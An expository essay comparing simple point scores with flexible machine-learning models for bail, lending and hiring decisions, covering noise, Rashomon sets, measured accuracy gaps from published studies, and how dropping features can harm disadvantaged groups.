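These studies all compare formulas with people. A neural network is also a fixed procedure, so it would count as mechanical prediction. The findings are a good reason for an employer to stop combining test results and interview ratings by gut feeling, but they don't show whether a point score or boosted trees would be the better replacement.

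### Noisy outcomes shrink the gap

Noise is the part of the outcome that the recorded features don't determine. Two borrowers with identical files can have different outcomes because one of them later loses their job.

Suppose a flexible model has learned the true pattern exactly, while a simple rule misjudges it for 10 percent of applicants. If everyone followed the pattern, the flexible model would be 100 percent accurate and the simple rule 90 percent. Now suppose 30 percent of people depart from the pattern at random. The flexible model is then right 70 percent of the time. The simple rule is right for 70 percent of the applicants whose pattern it judges correctly and, by luck, for 30 percent of those whose pattern it misjudges, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 66 percent. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4. In general, if a share ρ of people depart from the pattern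 at random, this multiplies the gap by 1 − 2ρ.

Noise also makes the pattern harder to learn. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error of a measured error rate is 0.7 percentage points when the rate is 5 percent and 1.5 points when it is 35 percent, so luck plays a larger part in which model looks best when outcomes are noisier. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) flipped outcomes at random in four real datasets and trained decision trees on them. As they added noise, the trees' accuracy on new cases fell further below their accuracy on the training data, and the trees that did best on held-out data became shallower.

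People tend to overestimate how predictable outcomes are. A university dean told Dawes that a linear score's correlation of 0.4 with later faculty ratings was hardly better than the admissions committee's 0.2, since "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the dean was assuming, without evidence, that the rest of the variation was predictable.

But the amount of noise depends on what the institution records. If a lender adds a year of bank transactions to each file, some of the variation that looked random becomes predictable. Rudin (2025) writes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that complex neural networks have made no progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". This is plausible when every model gets the same short list of features, but less convincing when the flexible model can also use records that a point score would have to leave out.

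### Many nearly equal models

Very different models often fit the same records about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose error rate is within a chosen margin of the lowest. If the best model is wrong in 30 percent of cases and the margin is one percentage point, the set includes every model of that kind with an error rate of 31 percent or less. Rudin and Ustun argue that there is no inherent reason for such a large set to exclude readable models.

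Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, prove that the set contains simple models under three conditions:

- Every good flexible model has a simple model close by, at a distance of at most δ.
- The error measure is smooth, so moving a distance of δ changes the error by at most Kδ for some constant K.
- The Rashomon set is large enough to contain whole neighbourhoods of models and not just isolated ones.

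Each neighbourhood then contains at least one simple model, so a larger set contains more of them.

The first condition matters most. If the best flexible model has an error of 0.300 and Kδ is 0.008, the simple model next to it has an error of at most 0.308, however many other good models there are. The condition is plausible when scoring systems approximate other linear rules, because small changes to the weights make so little difference. It can fail badly when linear rules approximate models with interactions. The paper acknowledges that most of its conditions are hard to verify in practice.

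The paper also offers a more intuitive version of the argument, which treats the simple models as a random sample of all models. If 1 percent of all models are good, a sample of 500 has a more than 99 percent chance of including a good one. But linear rules aren't a random sample, since they all lack the same interactions. The measured shares of good models were also tiny. On 38 public datasets, even the shares the paper counts as large were around 10⁻³⁷ percent.

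The experiments are more useful than the sampling argument. Whenever the share of good models was comparatively large, the accuracy of five methods, ranging from logistic regression to boosted trees, differed by no more than about 5 percentage points. So an institution can train several kinds of model and, if they perform about equally well, expect to find a simple one that does too. A five-point difference could still cost a lender a lot of money. When the share of good models was small, the methods sometimes had similar accuracy and sometimes differed widely.

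Noise helps simple weights by making more models predict nearly equally well, though Semenova and colleagues say in their 2023 paper that the evidence for this link is mostly experimental. Data with little noise doesn't always need a complex model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a standard collection of handwritten digits, which has little noise but is easy for almost any method.

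Even a large Rashomon set doesn't guarantee that one of the good simple models is linear. Rudin found that boosting did no better than logistic regression at predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, but says that many other noisy problems need slightly more complexity, such as an additive model with a few curves or a small decision tree. Finding a good simple model can also be computationally hard. And two equally accurate models can reject different people and have different disparities between groups.

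### Where simple weights fail

Linear rules fail outright when one feature reverses the effect of another. Suppose a rural lender serves farmers, who earn most of their income at harvest, and employees, who earn monthly wages. Farmers make yearly loan payments but miss monthly ones. Employees make monthly payments but have spent the money by the time a yearly payment is due. Let x₁ be 1 for a farmer and 0 for an employee, and let x₂ be 1 for yearly instalments and 0 for monthly ones.

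| Borrower and loan | Outcome | What a correct linear rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| Employee, monthly | Repays | b > 0 |
| Farmer, yearly | Repays | w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 |
| Farmer, monthly | Defaults | w₁ + b ≤ 0 |
| Employee, yearly | Defaults | w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No weights can satisfy both, so if the four groups are equally large, the best linear rule is right for only 75 percent of borrowers. A plain additive model fails for the same reason. A two-question flow chart is right for every borrower. A linear rule can be too, but only if someone thinks to add a feature for "farmer with yearly instalments".

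Milder interactions reduce the accuracy of simple weights much less. In one experiment that Dawes reports, researchers assigned each ellipse a value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products, so the formula consisted entirely of interactions. An equal-weight sum of the three features still had a correlation of 0.97 with the assigned values, because increasing a feature never lowered an ellipse's value. Dawes calls this kind of relationship conditionally monotone, meaning that higher values of a feature always shift the outcome in the same direction, whatever the other features are.

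Effects that rise and then fall also break this condition. An employer might find that people with five years' experience do well, while those with none struggle and those with twenty soon leave. A rule with a single weight on experience can't select the people with five years without also selecting either the beginners or the veterans. Giving points for bands of experience, as in a credit scorecard, solves the problem. Bands also work for age in criminal justice, where Rudin objects to a constant number of points per year because the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off.

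A linear rule can handle features with opposite effects, but its weights must be chosen more carefully. Income and existing debt often rise together, although income counts for a borrower and debt counts against. Suppose their correlation is 0.5 and the best score is 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is income and x₂ is debt. Adding the two features gives a score that correlates only 0.50 with the best one. If the lender subtracts debt instead, as Wainer would advise, the correlation rises to 0.87. That is still well below the 0.98 in the first example, because income and *low* debt are negatively correlated.

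Simple weights are harder to use on text, images and video, because a fixed weight on a single pixel or letter means little. Jung and colleagues left image recognition out of their tests, and Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate vision and language. Rudin explains that these tasks have little noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Hiring from CVs combines both kinds of problem, because working out whether someone has managed a team is mostly a language task with little noise, but predicting whether that person will do the job well is very noisy.

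The two steps can therefore use different methods. Dawes recounts a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival. An employer could have a language model extract a few facts from each CV and then combine them with a point score. Applicants could check the addition, but not why the language model had concluded, for example, that they had never managed a team.

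## Measured accuracy in bail, lending and hiring

Most published tests compare a short score with a flexible model that uses every available feature. The short score is restricted in two ways, since it is linear and ignores most of the features. An institution can accept one restriction without the other, for example by using a linear rule with 40 features, so it helps to know how much each one reduces accuracy.

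### A two-feature rule for bail

Jung and colleagues build their rules with a method they call "select, regress and round", which needs only standard statistical software:

1. *Select.* Start with no features and keep adding whichever one most improves the fit, up to a chosen number k.
2. *Regress.* Fit a logistic regression to those k features, with a penalty that shrinks weak weights and can set them to zero.
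3. *Round.* Rescale the weights so that the largest has size M, then round each to the nearest whole number.

If the regression gives weights of 0.9, −0.4 and 0.1, and M is 3, the rescaled weights are 3, −1.33 and 0.33. They round to 3, −1 and 0, so the third feature drops out.

The researchers applied this method to 165,000 cases of non-violent offences from a large urban prosecutor's office between 2010 and 2015. They wanted to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date, which was the only risk that judges there could legally consider. Each case had 64 features. The software's first five choices included unstable housing and the type of defence lawyer, which people might reasonably object to scoring. After talking to experts in the prosecutor's office, the researchers kept only two features:

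| Age | Points | Earlier missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31 to 50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or older | 0 | | |

Suppose the court releases everyone with 3 points or fewer and sets bail for the rest. A 25-year-old who has never missed court gets 2 points and is released. A 25-year-old who has missed one court date gets 4 points and faces bail, while a 40-year-old with the same record gets 3 and is released.

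Judges released 69 percent of these defendants without bail. Jung and colleagues estimate that the two-feature rule would release 79 percent, so a third fewer people would face bail, and that the share missing court would fall from 13.3 to 13.0 percent. Across the possible cutoffs, the rule did almost exactly as well as a random forest and about as well as a logistic regression, both of which used all 64 features.

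These figures are partly estimates, because nobody knows whether the defendants whom judges didn't release would have missed court. The researchers tested how much an unrecorded trait could skew the estimates. A trait that doubled the odds of release, and doubled or halved the odds of missing court, typically changed the estimated share of defendants missing court by half a percentage point.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues had already found large gains over judges with a flexible model, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained boosted trees on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013. By their estimate, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk could cut pretrial crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. "Crime" in their main results means missing court. The headline figures compare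 an algorithm with judges, although people often cite the study as evidence for machine learning. The two-feature rule also beat nearly every judge in Jung and colleagues' data. Judges are easy to beat partly because they differ so much from one another. In that data, some released over 90 percent of defendants and others only about half.

### Predicting new offences

Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, compared short scoring systems with eight other methods on the records of 33,796 people who left prison in 15 American states in 1994. Each scoring system could use at most eight of the 48 yes-or-no features in the records, with whole-number weights from −10 to 10. When predicting an arrest of any kind within three years, the scoring systems had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.73 for boosted trees. The gap was 0.01 for drug offences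 and 0.02 for domestic violence.

For fatal violence the gap was much larger, with AUCs of 0.62 and 0.70. Only 0.7 percent of the former prisoners were arrested for such an offence, so the third of the data used for testing had about 80 cases. Each AUC therefore has a standard error of about 0.03, and the true gap could be a good deal smaller or larger. The random forest did no better than guessing on fatal violence, so flexible models don't always do better on rare outcomes.

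In one respect, these AUCs make the short scores look better than they would be in use. Zeng and colleagues trained 19 versions of each model, each with a different trade-off between false positives and false negatives, and calculated the AUC from all 19 together. A parole board that adopted one short score would get only one of those trade-offs. Zeng and colleagues' published example for arrests of any kind uses five features. It flags 77 percent of the people who were later arrested and 45 percent of those who weren't.

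Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, provide a more detailed comparison. They used 250,778 records with 40 features from Kentucky and 1,954 records from Broward County, Florida. In Kentucky the outcome was a new charge that led to a conviction, and in Broward it was any new charge. These were the AUCs for a two-year follow-up:

| Model | Kentucky | Broward |
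|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.759 | 0.655 |
| Random forest | 0.753 | 0.658 |
| Additive model with a few interactions | 0.751 | 0.664 |
| Logistic regression, all features | 0.745 | 0.670 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new-arrest score | 0.711 | 0.605 |
| Short whole-number score | 0.708 | 0.624 |
| COMPAS | not available | 0.631 |

In Kentucky, boosted trees did best on all 12 outcomes tested, but only by small margins. In Broward, no method was consistently best, and logistic regression did slightly better than boosted trees on this outcome. The Broward AUCs varied by about 0.02 across parts of the data, so small differences between methods mean little. The most likely reason for the different results is sample size, since boosted trees need many records to learn interactions reliably.

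Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretable models can predict as well as black boxes. This is roughly true of the additive model, which came within 0.008 of boosted trees in Kentucky. But the additive model can have a chart for each of its 40 features, and nobody could work out its score by hand. The short score was 0.051 behind boosted trees. It gives one point each for having at least two, at least three, and at least five prior arrests that led to a conviction. Although it uses only this one feature, it predicted almost as well as the Public Safety Assessment's seven-factor score.

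The best-known result of this kind comes from a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid, described in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They recruited 400 people online and showed each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants. The participants' predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend within two years were correct 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also found that a linear rule using only age and the number of earlier convictions was as accurate as COMPAS.

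When a simple rule matches or beats COMPAS, that is good evidence that COMPAS asks many unnecessary questions. It is weak evidence about linearity, because COMPAS is itself roughly a weighted sum, according to its documentation. COMPAS is also an easy standard to meet, since in Broward County it did worse than logistic regression on basic court records.

Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models*, trained several kinds of model on parole data from Georgia. They found trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and interpretability, and no model was best on all three.

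### The cost of linearity and the cost of brevity

Logistic regression with all the features is linear but not short, so we can use it to separate the effects of linearity and shortness. The gap between boosted trees and this regression is roughly the accuracy lost by being linear, and the gap between the regression and the short score is roughly the accuracy lost by using fewer features and rounder weights. The first four rows below use AUCs from Wang and colleagues, and the last two use those from Zeng and colleagues.

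| Data and outcome | Boosted trees | Logistic, all features | Short score | Cost of linearity | Cost of brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, any offence, two years | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.708 | 0.014 | 0.037 |
| Kentucky, any offence, six months | 0.785 | 0.761 | 0.737 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Kentucky, felony, six months | 0.831 | 0.799 | 0.790 | 0.032 | 0.009 |
| Broward, any offence, two years | 0.655 | 0.670 | 0.624 | −0.015 | 0.046 |
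| 15 states, any arrest, three years | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 15 states, fatal violence, three years | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

In four of the six rows, using fewer features reduces accuracy more than using a linear rule does. A court that found a short score too inaccurate could therefore often recover most of the lost accuracy by adding features while keeping fixed weights. It would lose the ability to add up the score by hand, but software usually does the addition.

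The Kentucky felony row shows the opposite pattern, partly because a plain logistic regression counts the tenth prior arrest as heavily as the first. Wang and colleagues also tested a linear rule with separate weights for conditions such as "at least two prior arrests", which had an AUC of 0.813 for felonies, compared with 0.799 for the plain regression. The additive model, which could also use a few interactions, reached 0.820. So allowing curves and a few interactions removes about two-thirds of the apparent loss of accuracy from linearity.

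The same comparison came out differently on Jung and colleagues' 21 public datasets. Their five-feature rules did about as well as logistic regression with all the features (20 on average), and rounding the weights lowered AUC by less than one percentage point. Random forests scored 5 points higher than the short rules on average, so nearly all of the gap came from restricting the rules to be linear. But the datasets include chess endgames and poisonous mushrooms, where the features determine the outcome almost completely, and every linear model did badly on one of the chess datasets. Lending and bail are much noisier, so the 5-point average probably overstates what a bank or court would lose by using a short rule.

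### Training data from another place

Many courts use a score developed elsewhere. Wang and colleagues examined how well this works by training models on data from one of two places and testing them on data from the other, using only the features in both datasets.

Boosted trees trained and tested in Kentucky had an AUC of 0.757 for predicting any offence within two years. Boosted trees trained in Broward had an AUC of 0.689 in Kentucky, lower than the 0.704 of a short score trained on Kentucky records. In Broward, a short score trained locally had an AUC of 0.622, about the same as the 0.617 of boosted trees trained in Kentucky.

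Some of this loss may arise because one dataset counts convictions and the other counts charges. The risk of a new offence also peaked at different ages, between 18 and 29 in Broward and in the early to mid-thirties in Kentucky. Almost every Broward score used age in some form, but none of the short scores trained in Kentucky for the two-year outcomes gave points specifically for being under 25.

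A court choosing between a vendor's flexible model and its own short score should test both on its past cases rather than rely on the AUC in the vendor's brochure.

### Lending

Jung and colleagues also tried their method on 1,000 German credit records. A random forest using all 20 features had an AUC of 0.80, and a rule using five features had an AUC of 0.78. The test used only 100 of the records, about 30 of them bad credit risks, so each AUC has a standard error of about 0.05, and the true gap could easily be zero or several times the measured 0.02.

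The published table of points also seems to have its label backwards. The points are labeled as a risk of default, but applicants with larger savings or a guarantor get more of them, so they almost certainly count towards good credit. This doesn't affect the comparison of AUCs, and people can spot this kind of mistake in a short table.

Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, ran a much larger test. They used Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. They trained the models on three-quarters of the borrowers and tested them on the rest:

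| Model | Features used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 0.8415 |
| Chi and Birbil's whole-number score | 4 | 0.8413 |
| XGBoost | all | 0.8388 |
| A faster version of their score | 2 | 0.8362 |
| RiskSLIM, an earlier whole-number score | 4 | 0.8136 |

The four-feature score matched boosted trees on simplified records, so the test doesn't show how much boosted trees would gain from the full ones. The original records count how often each borrower had been 30, 60 or 90 days late. Before training any of the models, Chi and Birbil merged these counts into a single yes-or-no feature, so a borrower who was a month late once looks the same as one who was three months late ten times. They also reduced age and the number of loans to yes-or-no features. Logistic regression loses little from this, but boosted trees lose much of the detail they could have used. XGBoost also ran on fixed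 settings, whereas a bank would tune them.

An example score that Chi and Birbil publish for this dataset shows how much the simplification matters, because it treats ten late payments the same as one. It gives 9 points for any previous late payment and 1 point for each 10 percent of the credit limit in use, with small adjustments for age and other loans. A 40-year-old who uses half the limit and has no other loans or late payments gets 5 points, for an estimated risk of 2.8 percent. One late payment raises the total to 14 points and the estimated risk to 14 percent.

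The results also depend on how the software finds the score. RiskSLIM produced a rule of the same form and length as Chi and Birbil's, but its AUC was 0.028 lower. That difference is larger than the one between logistic regression and XGBoost in any of the two-year Kentucky comparisons. A short score may therefore perform badly because of how its weights were found rather than because it is short.

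Most of these tests used random forests or boosted trees, which were for years the strongest standard methods for data in tables. Foundation models for tables are now serious rivals. They are trained on huge numbers of artificial datasets before they are used on any real one. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues introduced a version of TabPFN, the best-known of these models, in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2025). On datasets with up to 10,000 records, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours.

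This matters most for small lenders and courts, which have few records. Boosted trees did no better than logistic regression on Broward's 1,954 records, but a model pretrained on other tables might do better with so few. It can't predict noise in the outcome, so the gain may still be small. Until someone tests the newer models on the same bail and loan records, the accuracy gaps measured with older models are best read as lower estimates of what a flexible model can add.

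### What a gap of 0.02 means in people

Suppose a flexible model has a true AUC of 0.80 and a short score has one of 0.78, as in the German data. A lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 would default, and approves the 8,000 with the best scores.

If the scores of good and bad borrowers follow normal distributions with equal variance, the averages of the two groups are √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) standard deviations apart, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 1.19 for the flexible model and 1.09 for the short score. We can then find the cutoff that approves 8,000 people under each model and count the borrowers on either side:

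| | Flexible model | Short score |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would default | 425 | 458 |
| Approved, would repay | 7,575 | 7,542 |
| Refused, would repay | 1,425 | 1,458 |

The short score leads to 33 more defaults than the flexible model and, because the number of loans is fixed, 33 more refusals of people who would have repaid. For a lender with a million applicants a year, that is 3,300 extra defaults. If each costs $5,000, the lender loses $16.5 million a year, on top of the lost profit from the good borrowers it refused. It would be worth paying a large team to build and audit the flexible model.

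Now suppose the same gap and rates apply to a county court with 2,000 defendants a year. With the less accurate model, about seven more people would miss court, and the court would detain about seven more who would have turned up. Those seven detentions matter a great deal to the people concerned. But the number of released defendants who miss court would vary by about nine from year to year through chance alone, so the court could hardly tell which model was better. It would also gain much more from using any good rule than from choosing the better model. Jung and colleagues estimate that replacing the judges' decisions with the two-feature rule would spare 10 percent of defendants from bail, or 200 people in a court of this size.

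The comparison would have a different result for a small credit union, or for a state that used one score in every court. The size of the gap in accuracy matters less than that gap multiplied by the number of decisions and the harm done by each mistake.

### Hiring

Good comparisons of simple linear rules and flexible models are scarcer in hiring, because employers seldom publish how well the people they hired did their jobs. The large reviews of personnel selection compare formulas only with human judgement. Evidence from other fields gives some idea of how the two kinds of model would compare in hiring.

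Many employers have only a few hundred past hires in a given role. Chi and Birbil tested their methods on several public datasets of about this size. In one, the task is to predict from three features which of 306 breast cancer patients survived after surgery. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.93 on the patients it was trained on but only 0.67 on new ones, compared with 0.68 for logistic regression. On a dataset of 303 heart patients, XGBoost had a perfect AUC of 1.00 in training and 0.89 on new patients, about the same as a logistic regression that dropped two-thirds of the features.

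An employer should ignore any accuracy figure that a vendor calculated on the same staff it used to train the model. This applies especially to models like those of pymetrics, which could learn a client's preferences from as few as 50 current employees. With so few examples, a flexible model is much more likely to find accidental interactions between variables than real ones.

Flexible models don't always gain much from more data. Chi and Birbil also used census records of 32,561 adults to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.894, logistic regression had 0.891, and a whole-number score with about 22 features had 0.880. The features, such as education and occupation, resemble those on an application form, although earnings aren't the same as job performance.

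Flexible models have more of an advantage on text. On 4,601 emails, described mostly by how often certain words appeared, XGBoost recognised spam with an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.959 for logistic regression and 0.951 for the whole-number score. Given a random spam email and a random legitimate one, the whole-number score ranked them wrongly almost four times as often as XGBoost did. But recognising spam is more like extracting facts from a CV than predicting job performance.

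Language models that screen CVs are hard to compare with point scores. The language model reads the whole document, while the score uses a few facts from a form, so a difference in accuracy could come from the extra information or from the way the model combines it. An employer could separate these effects by having the language model extract facts from each CV and then using both a linear rule and a flexible model to predict performance from those facts. If the linear rule did as well as the flexible model, the language model would be useful for reading CVs but unnecessary for ranking applicants.

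The choice of outcome matters even more. Employers can easily check whether a language model agrees with their recruiters, because they have thousands of past decisions to compare. But high agreement shows only that the model imitates the recruiters, including their mistakes. A useful test requires job performance ratings, or at least records of who stayed, and employers have these only for the applicants they hired.

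## How simplifying a rule can hurt disadvantaged groups

Measures such as AUC average over all applicants, so a small loss of accuracy can still fall mostly on one group. Dropping a feature does the most harm to the people for whom it was the best evidence. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) gives the example of a college that stops reading admissions essays. Excellent writers from poorly funded schools can then no longer show their ability. If applicants from those schools write weaker essays on average, the college also has a new reason to mark them down, because the school is now a clue to the quality of the unread essay. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove a theorem about each problem.

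### Pooling applicants into cells

In their model, each applicant has a list of yes-or-no features, x, and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. A function f(x) gives the applicant's true value to the institution, such as their productivity. Two applicants with the same features have the same value, whichever group they belong to. Group D is disadvantaged because a smaller share of its members have the features that lead to high values. More precisely, if f(x) > f(x′), the ratio of A applicants to D applicants is higher among people with features x than among people with features x′.

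Suppose an employer has 200 applicants, 100 from each group, and knows whether each has a qualification and whether each has experience:

| Qualification | Experience | True value | Group A | Group D | Ratio of A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1.0 | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Yes | No | 0.6 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| No | No | 0.1 | 20 | 60 | 0.33 |

The ratio falls with the true value, so the condition holds.

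A simple rule pools these applicants into cells. People in a cell share the same values of some features but can differ on the rest, and they all get the same score, which is the cell's average true value. Ignoring experience produces two cells, one for people with the qualification and one for people without it. A short decision tree also pools people, because it assigns them to cells without using all of their features. The institution selects whole cells in order of score, and picks at random within the last one if there aren't enough places for everyone in it.

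### Four ways to fill 100 places

If the employer looks only at the qualification, the top cell contains 60 people from A and 20 from D, with an average value of 0.85. The other 120 people have an average value of 0.233, and two-thirds of them are from D. The employer takes all 80 from the top cell and 20 at random from the lower cell. The people selected have an average value of (80 × 0.85 + 20 × 0.233)/100, or 0.727, and a third of them are from D.

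The table compares this rule with three others. The last column gives the equal opportunity gap between the groups, calculated by treating the true value as the chance of doing the job well.

| Rule | Average value | Share from D | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification only | 0.727 | 33.3% | 26 points |
| Qualification, then D's experienced applicants | 0.78 | 40% | 0 points |
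| Qualification and group membership | 0.74 | 20% | 41 points |
| Qualification and experience | 0.78 | 30% | 23 points |

The second rule moves D's 20 experienced applicants to the front of the lower cell. Their value is 0.5, above the cell's average of 0.233, so the employer gets better staff and selects more people from D.

The third rule still leaves out experience but uses group membership. Among people without the qualification, the average value is 0.3 for members of A and 0.2 for members of D, so the last 20 places all go to A. The employer gains a little, and D's share falls to 20 percent.

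The fourth rule ranks everyone by true value. It selects better people than the first rule, which uses the qualification alone, and slightly reduces the equal opportunity gap. But it selects fewer people from D, 30 compared with about 33. We would expect 21 of those 30 to do well, compared with fewer than 19 of those selected from D by the first rule. Whether the extra feature helps group D therefore depends on whether we count everyone selected or only those who would succeed.

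### Why every simple rule can be improved

A rule is "simple" here if it pools people of different true values into cells of the kind described above. The first theorem shows that every simple rule has an alternative that is at least as good on both average value and D's share for any number of places, and strictly better on both for some number of places.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove this by finding people whom the pooling has misranked. If a pooled cell contains both groups, it contains the same combinations of features for each, so some of the best people in it are from D. The institution can move these members of D into their own cell and rank it higher. Their value is above the old cell's average and they all belong to D, so both measures improve.

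The proof is harder when the rule already uses group membership and every pooled cell contains only one group. The disadvantage condition then guarantees that, for some combination of features, A applicants score higher than D applicants with the same true value. If that value is at least as high as A's score, the institution moves some D applicants up. If it is no higher than D's score, the institution moves some A applicants down. If it lies between the two scores, the institution puts a few people from each group together in a new cell between the old ones.

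The third rule in the table is an example of this harder case. It gives experienced applicants without the qualification a score of 0.3 if they are from A and 0.2 if they are from D, although their true value is 0.5 in both groups. Moving the D applicants up gives the same result as the second rule.

### Why pooling makes group membership useful

The second theorem covers rules that ignore group membership. If such a rule pools people of different true values, there is always some number of places for which splitting its cells by group raises the average value of the people selected and lowers D's share. In any pooled cell, A's members have a higher average value because more of them have the better combinations of features. An employer that cares only about productivity will therefore want to rank them first. If that employer could see both features, it would gain nothing from knowing anyone's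 group.

Group membership can even be the most useful single fact. Suppose there are three qualifications, and people do well if they have at least two of them. In group A, 90 percent of people have each qualification, compared with 10 percent in group D, and within each group the qualifications are independent of one another. If the employer can check only one fact and selects the better half of applicants, 91 percent of those selected by a qualification will do well, compared with 97 percent of those selected for belonging to A, although group membership has no effect of its own. Software that builds a very short score may therefore use a postcode that closely tracks group membership instead of a qualification that matters.

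Governments can cause similar harm when they remove a feature to help people. "Ban-the-box" policies stop employers from asking about criminal records on the application form. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a field experiment by Agan and Starr in which racial disparities in callbacks increased significantly where such policies took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see criminal records used race to guess who had one. The lecture slides *Economics, Discrimination and Inequality* point out that applicants with a record would get more callbacks, so the policy helps some people and hurts others. In lending, *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information* describes the same trade-off when a credit bureau deletes records of default. People who defaulted can gain, possibly by hurting people who never did, whom lenders can no longer tell apart from them.

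Dropping a feature from a credit model may not remove its influence. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) found that a retrained model generally uses other features correlated with the dropped one instead. When retraining did reduce the disparity between groups, accuracy almost always fell substantially.

### What the theorems don't cover

The improved rule in the example treats experienced applicants without the qualification differently depending on their group. Anti-discrimination law often forbids this when the groups differ by race or sex. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that group D could instead be people from poor districts, whom institutions can often favour openly. They add that lawmakers need to know the drawbacks of banning such differences in treatment.

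In the example, no rule that ignores group membership can meet the first theorem's guarantee for every number of places. With 80 places, the people with the qualification are the only group of 80 whose average value is as high as 0.85, so they must come first. Among the remaining 120, moving experienced people forward lowers D's share, because D makes up half of the experienced people but two-thirds of all 120. The same problem arises within the first 80.

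But an employer with exactly 100 places doesn't need a rule that works for every number of places. It could use both features and give experience slightly more weight than the qualification. It would then select all 90 experienced people and 10 of the 30 who have only the qualification. Those selected would have an average value of 0.76, which is higher than under the first rule, and a third would come from D, the same share as under that rule. The employer wouldn't have to use group membership to get this result.

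This alternative is a linear rule. The exact ranking is too, because the true values equal 0.1 + 0.5 × qualification + 0.4 × experience. The harm in the example comes entirely from dropping a feature. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to linear approximations, which can give every combination of features a different score.

A linear rule can also hurt a group by ranking people wrongly, but which group it will hurt isn't predictable. For the rural lender whose farmers and employees need opposite repayment schedules, one of the most accurate linear rules rejects every farmer, and an equally accurate one rejects every employee.

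The theorems apply more to coarse points than to linearity. A scoring system pools everyone with the same total, even if they reached it in different ways. A more general version of the first theorem covers any rule that ignores group membership and pools people of different true values, as long as it ranks the pools by their true averages. It therefore applies to a point score if higher totals go with better outcomes, and to a flexible model if the model merges people who differ in value, as decision trees do when they stop splitting.

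The theorems also need group D to be at a disadvantage at every level of value. A lower average isn't enough, as another of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples shows. Scaled to 1,000 applicants, it looks like this:

| First feature | Second feature | True value | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 40 | 60 |
| Yes | No | 0.6 | 60 | 20 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | 60 | 70 |
| No | No | 0.02 | 340 | 350 |

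Group A has the higher average overall, at 0.182 compared with 0.174 for group D. But among people with the first feature, D's average is 0.825 and A's is 0.72, and D's is also slightly higher among people without it. An employer that saw only the first feature and then learned each applicant's group would favour D. With 20 yes-or-no features there are over a million combinations, and real data will hardly ever satisfy the disadvantage condition for every pair of them. The theorems are therefore more useful for describing how pooling can do harm than for predicting the effect of a particular score.

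The model also assumes that the institution knows every true value exactly. But a lender might have records of only 20 past borrowers like the ones it wants to move up. If half of them repaid, the standard error of that rate is 11 percentage points, so the lender could easily move up the wrong people. Pooling them with similar borrowers gives a steadier estimate. Outcome data can also be biased. If police arrest members of D more often for the same conduct, a model with more features may predict arrests better but rank people less accurately by their conduct.

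### Sparse scores on real records

Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon Sets*, measured how a limit on the number of features affects disparity. They used census, credit card and criminal records, mostly in training samples of 500 people. For each sample, they found the most accurate scoring system. They then limited the number of nonzero weights and used mixed-integer optimisation to find the largest disparity in each direction among scoring systems that met the limit and were nearly as accurate as the best one.

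They define "close" as a share of the distance between the lowest error rate and the error rate from always predicting the more common outcome. If those two rates were 10 and 25 percent, a 20 percent margin would allow an error rate of up to 13 percent.

The census task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. At the 20 percent margin, every scoring system with fewer than 20 nonzero weights predicted high earnings more often for men than for women, on average across the samples. Systems with more weights could reverse this gap in demographic parity. When Langlade and colleagues measured equal opportunity, by comparing only people who were high earners, even the sparser systems could favour women.

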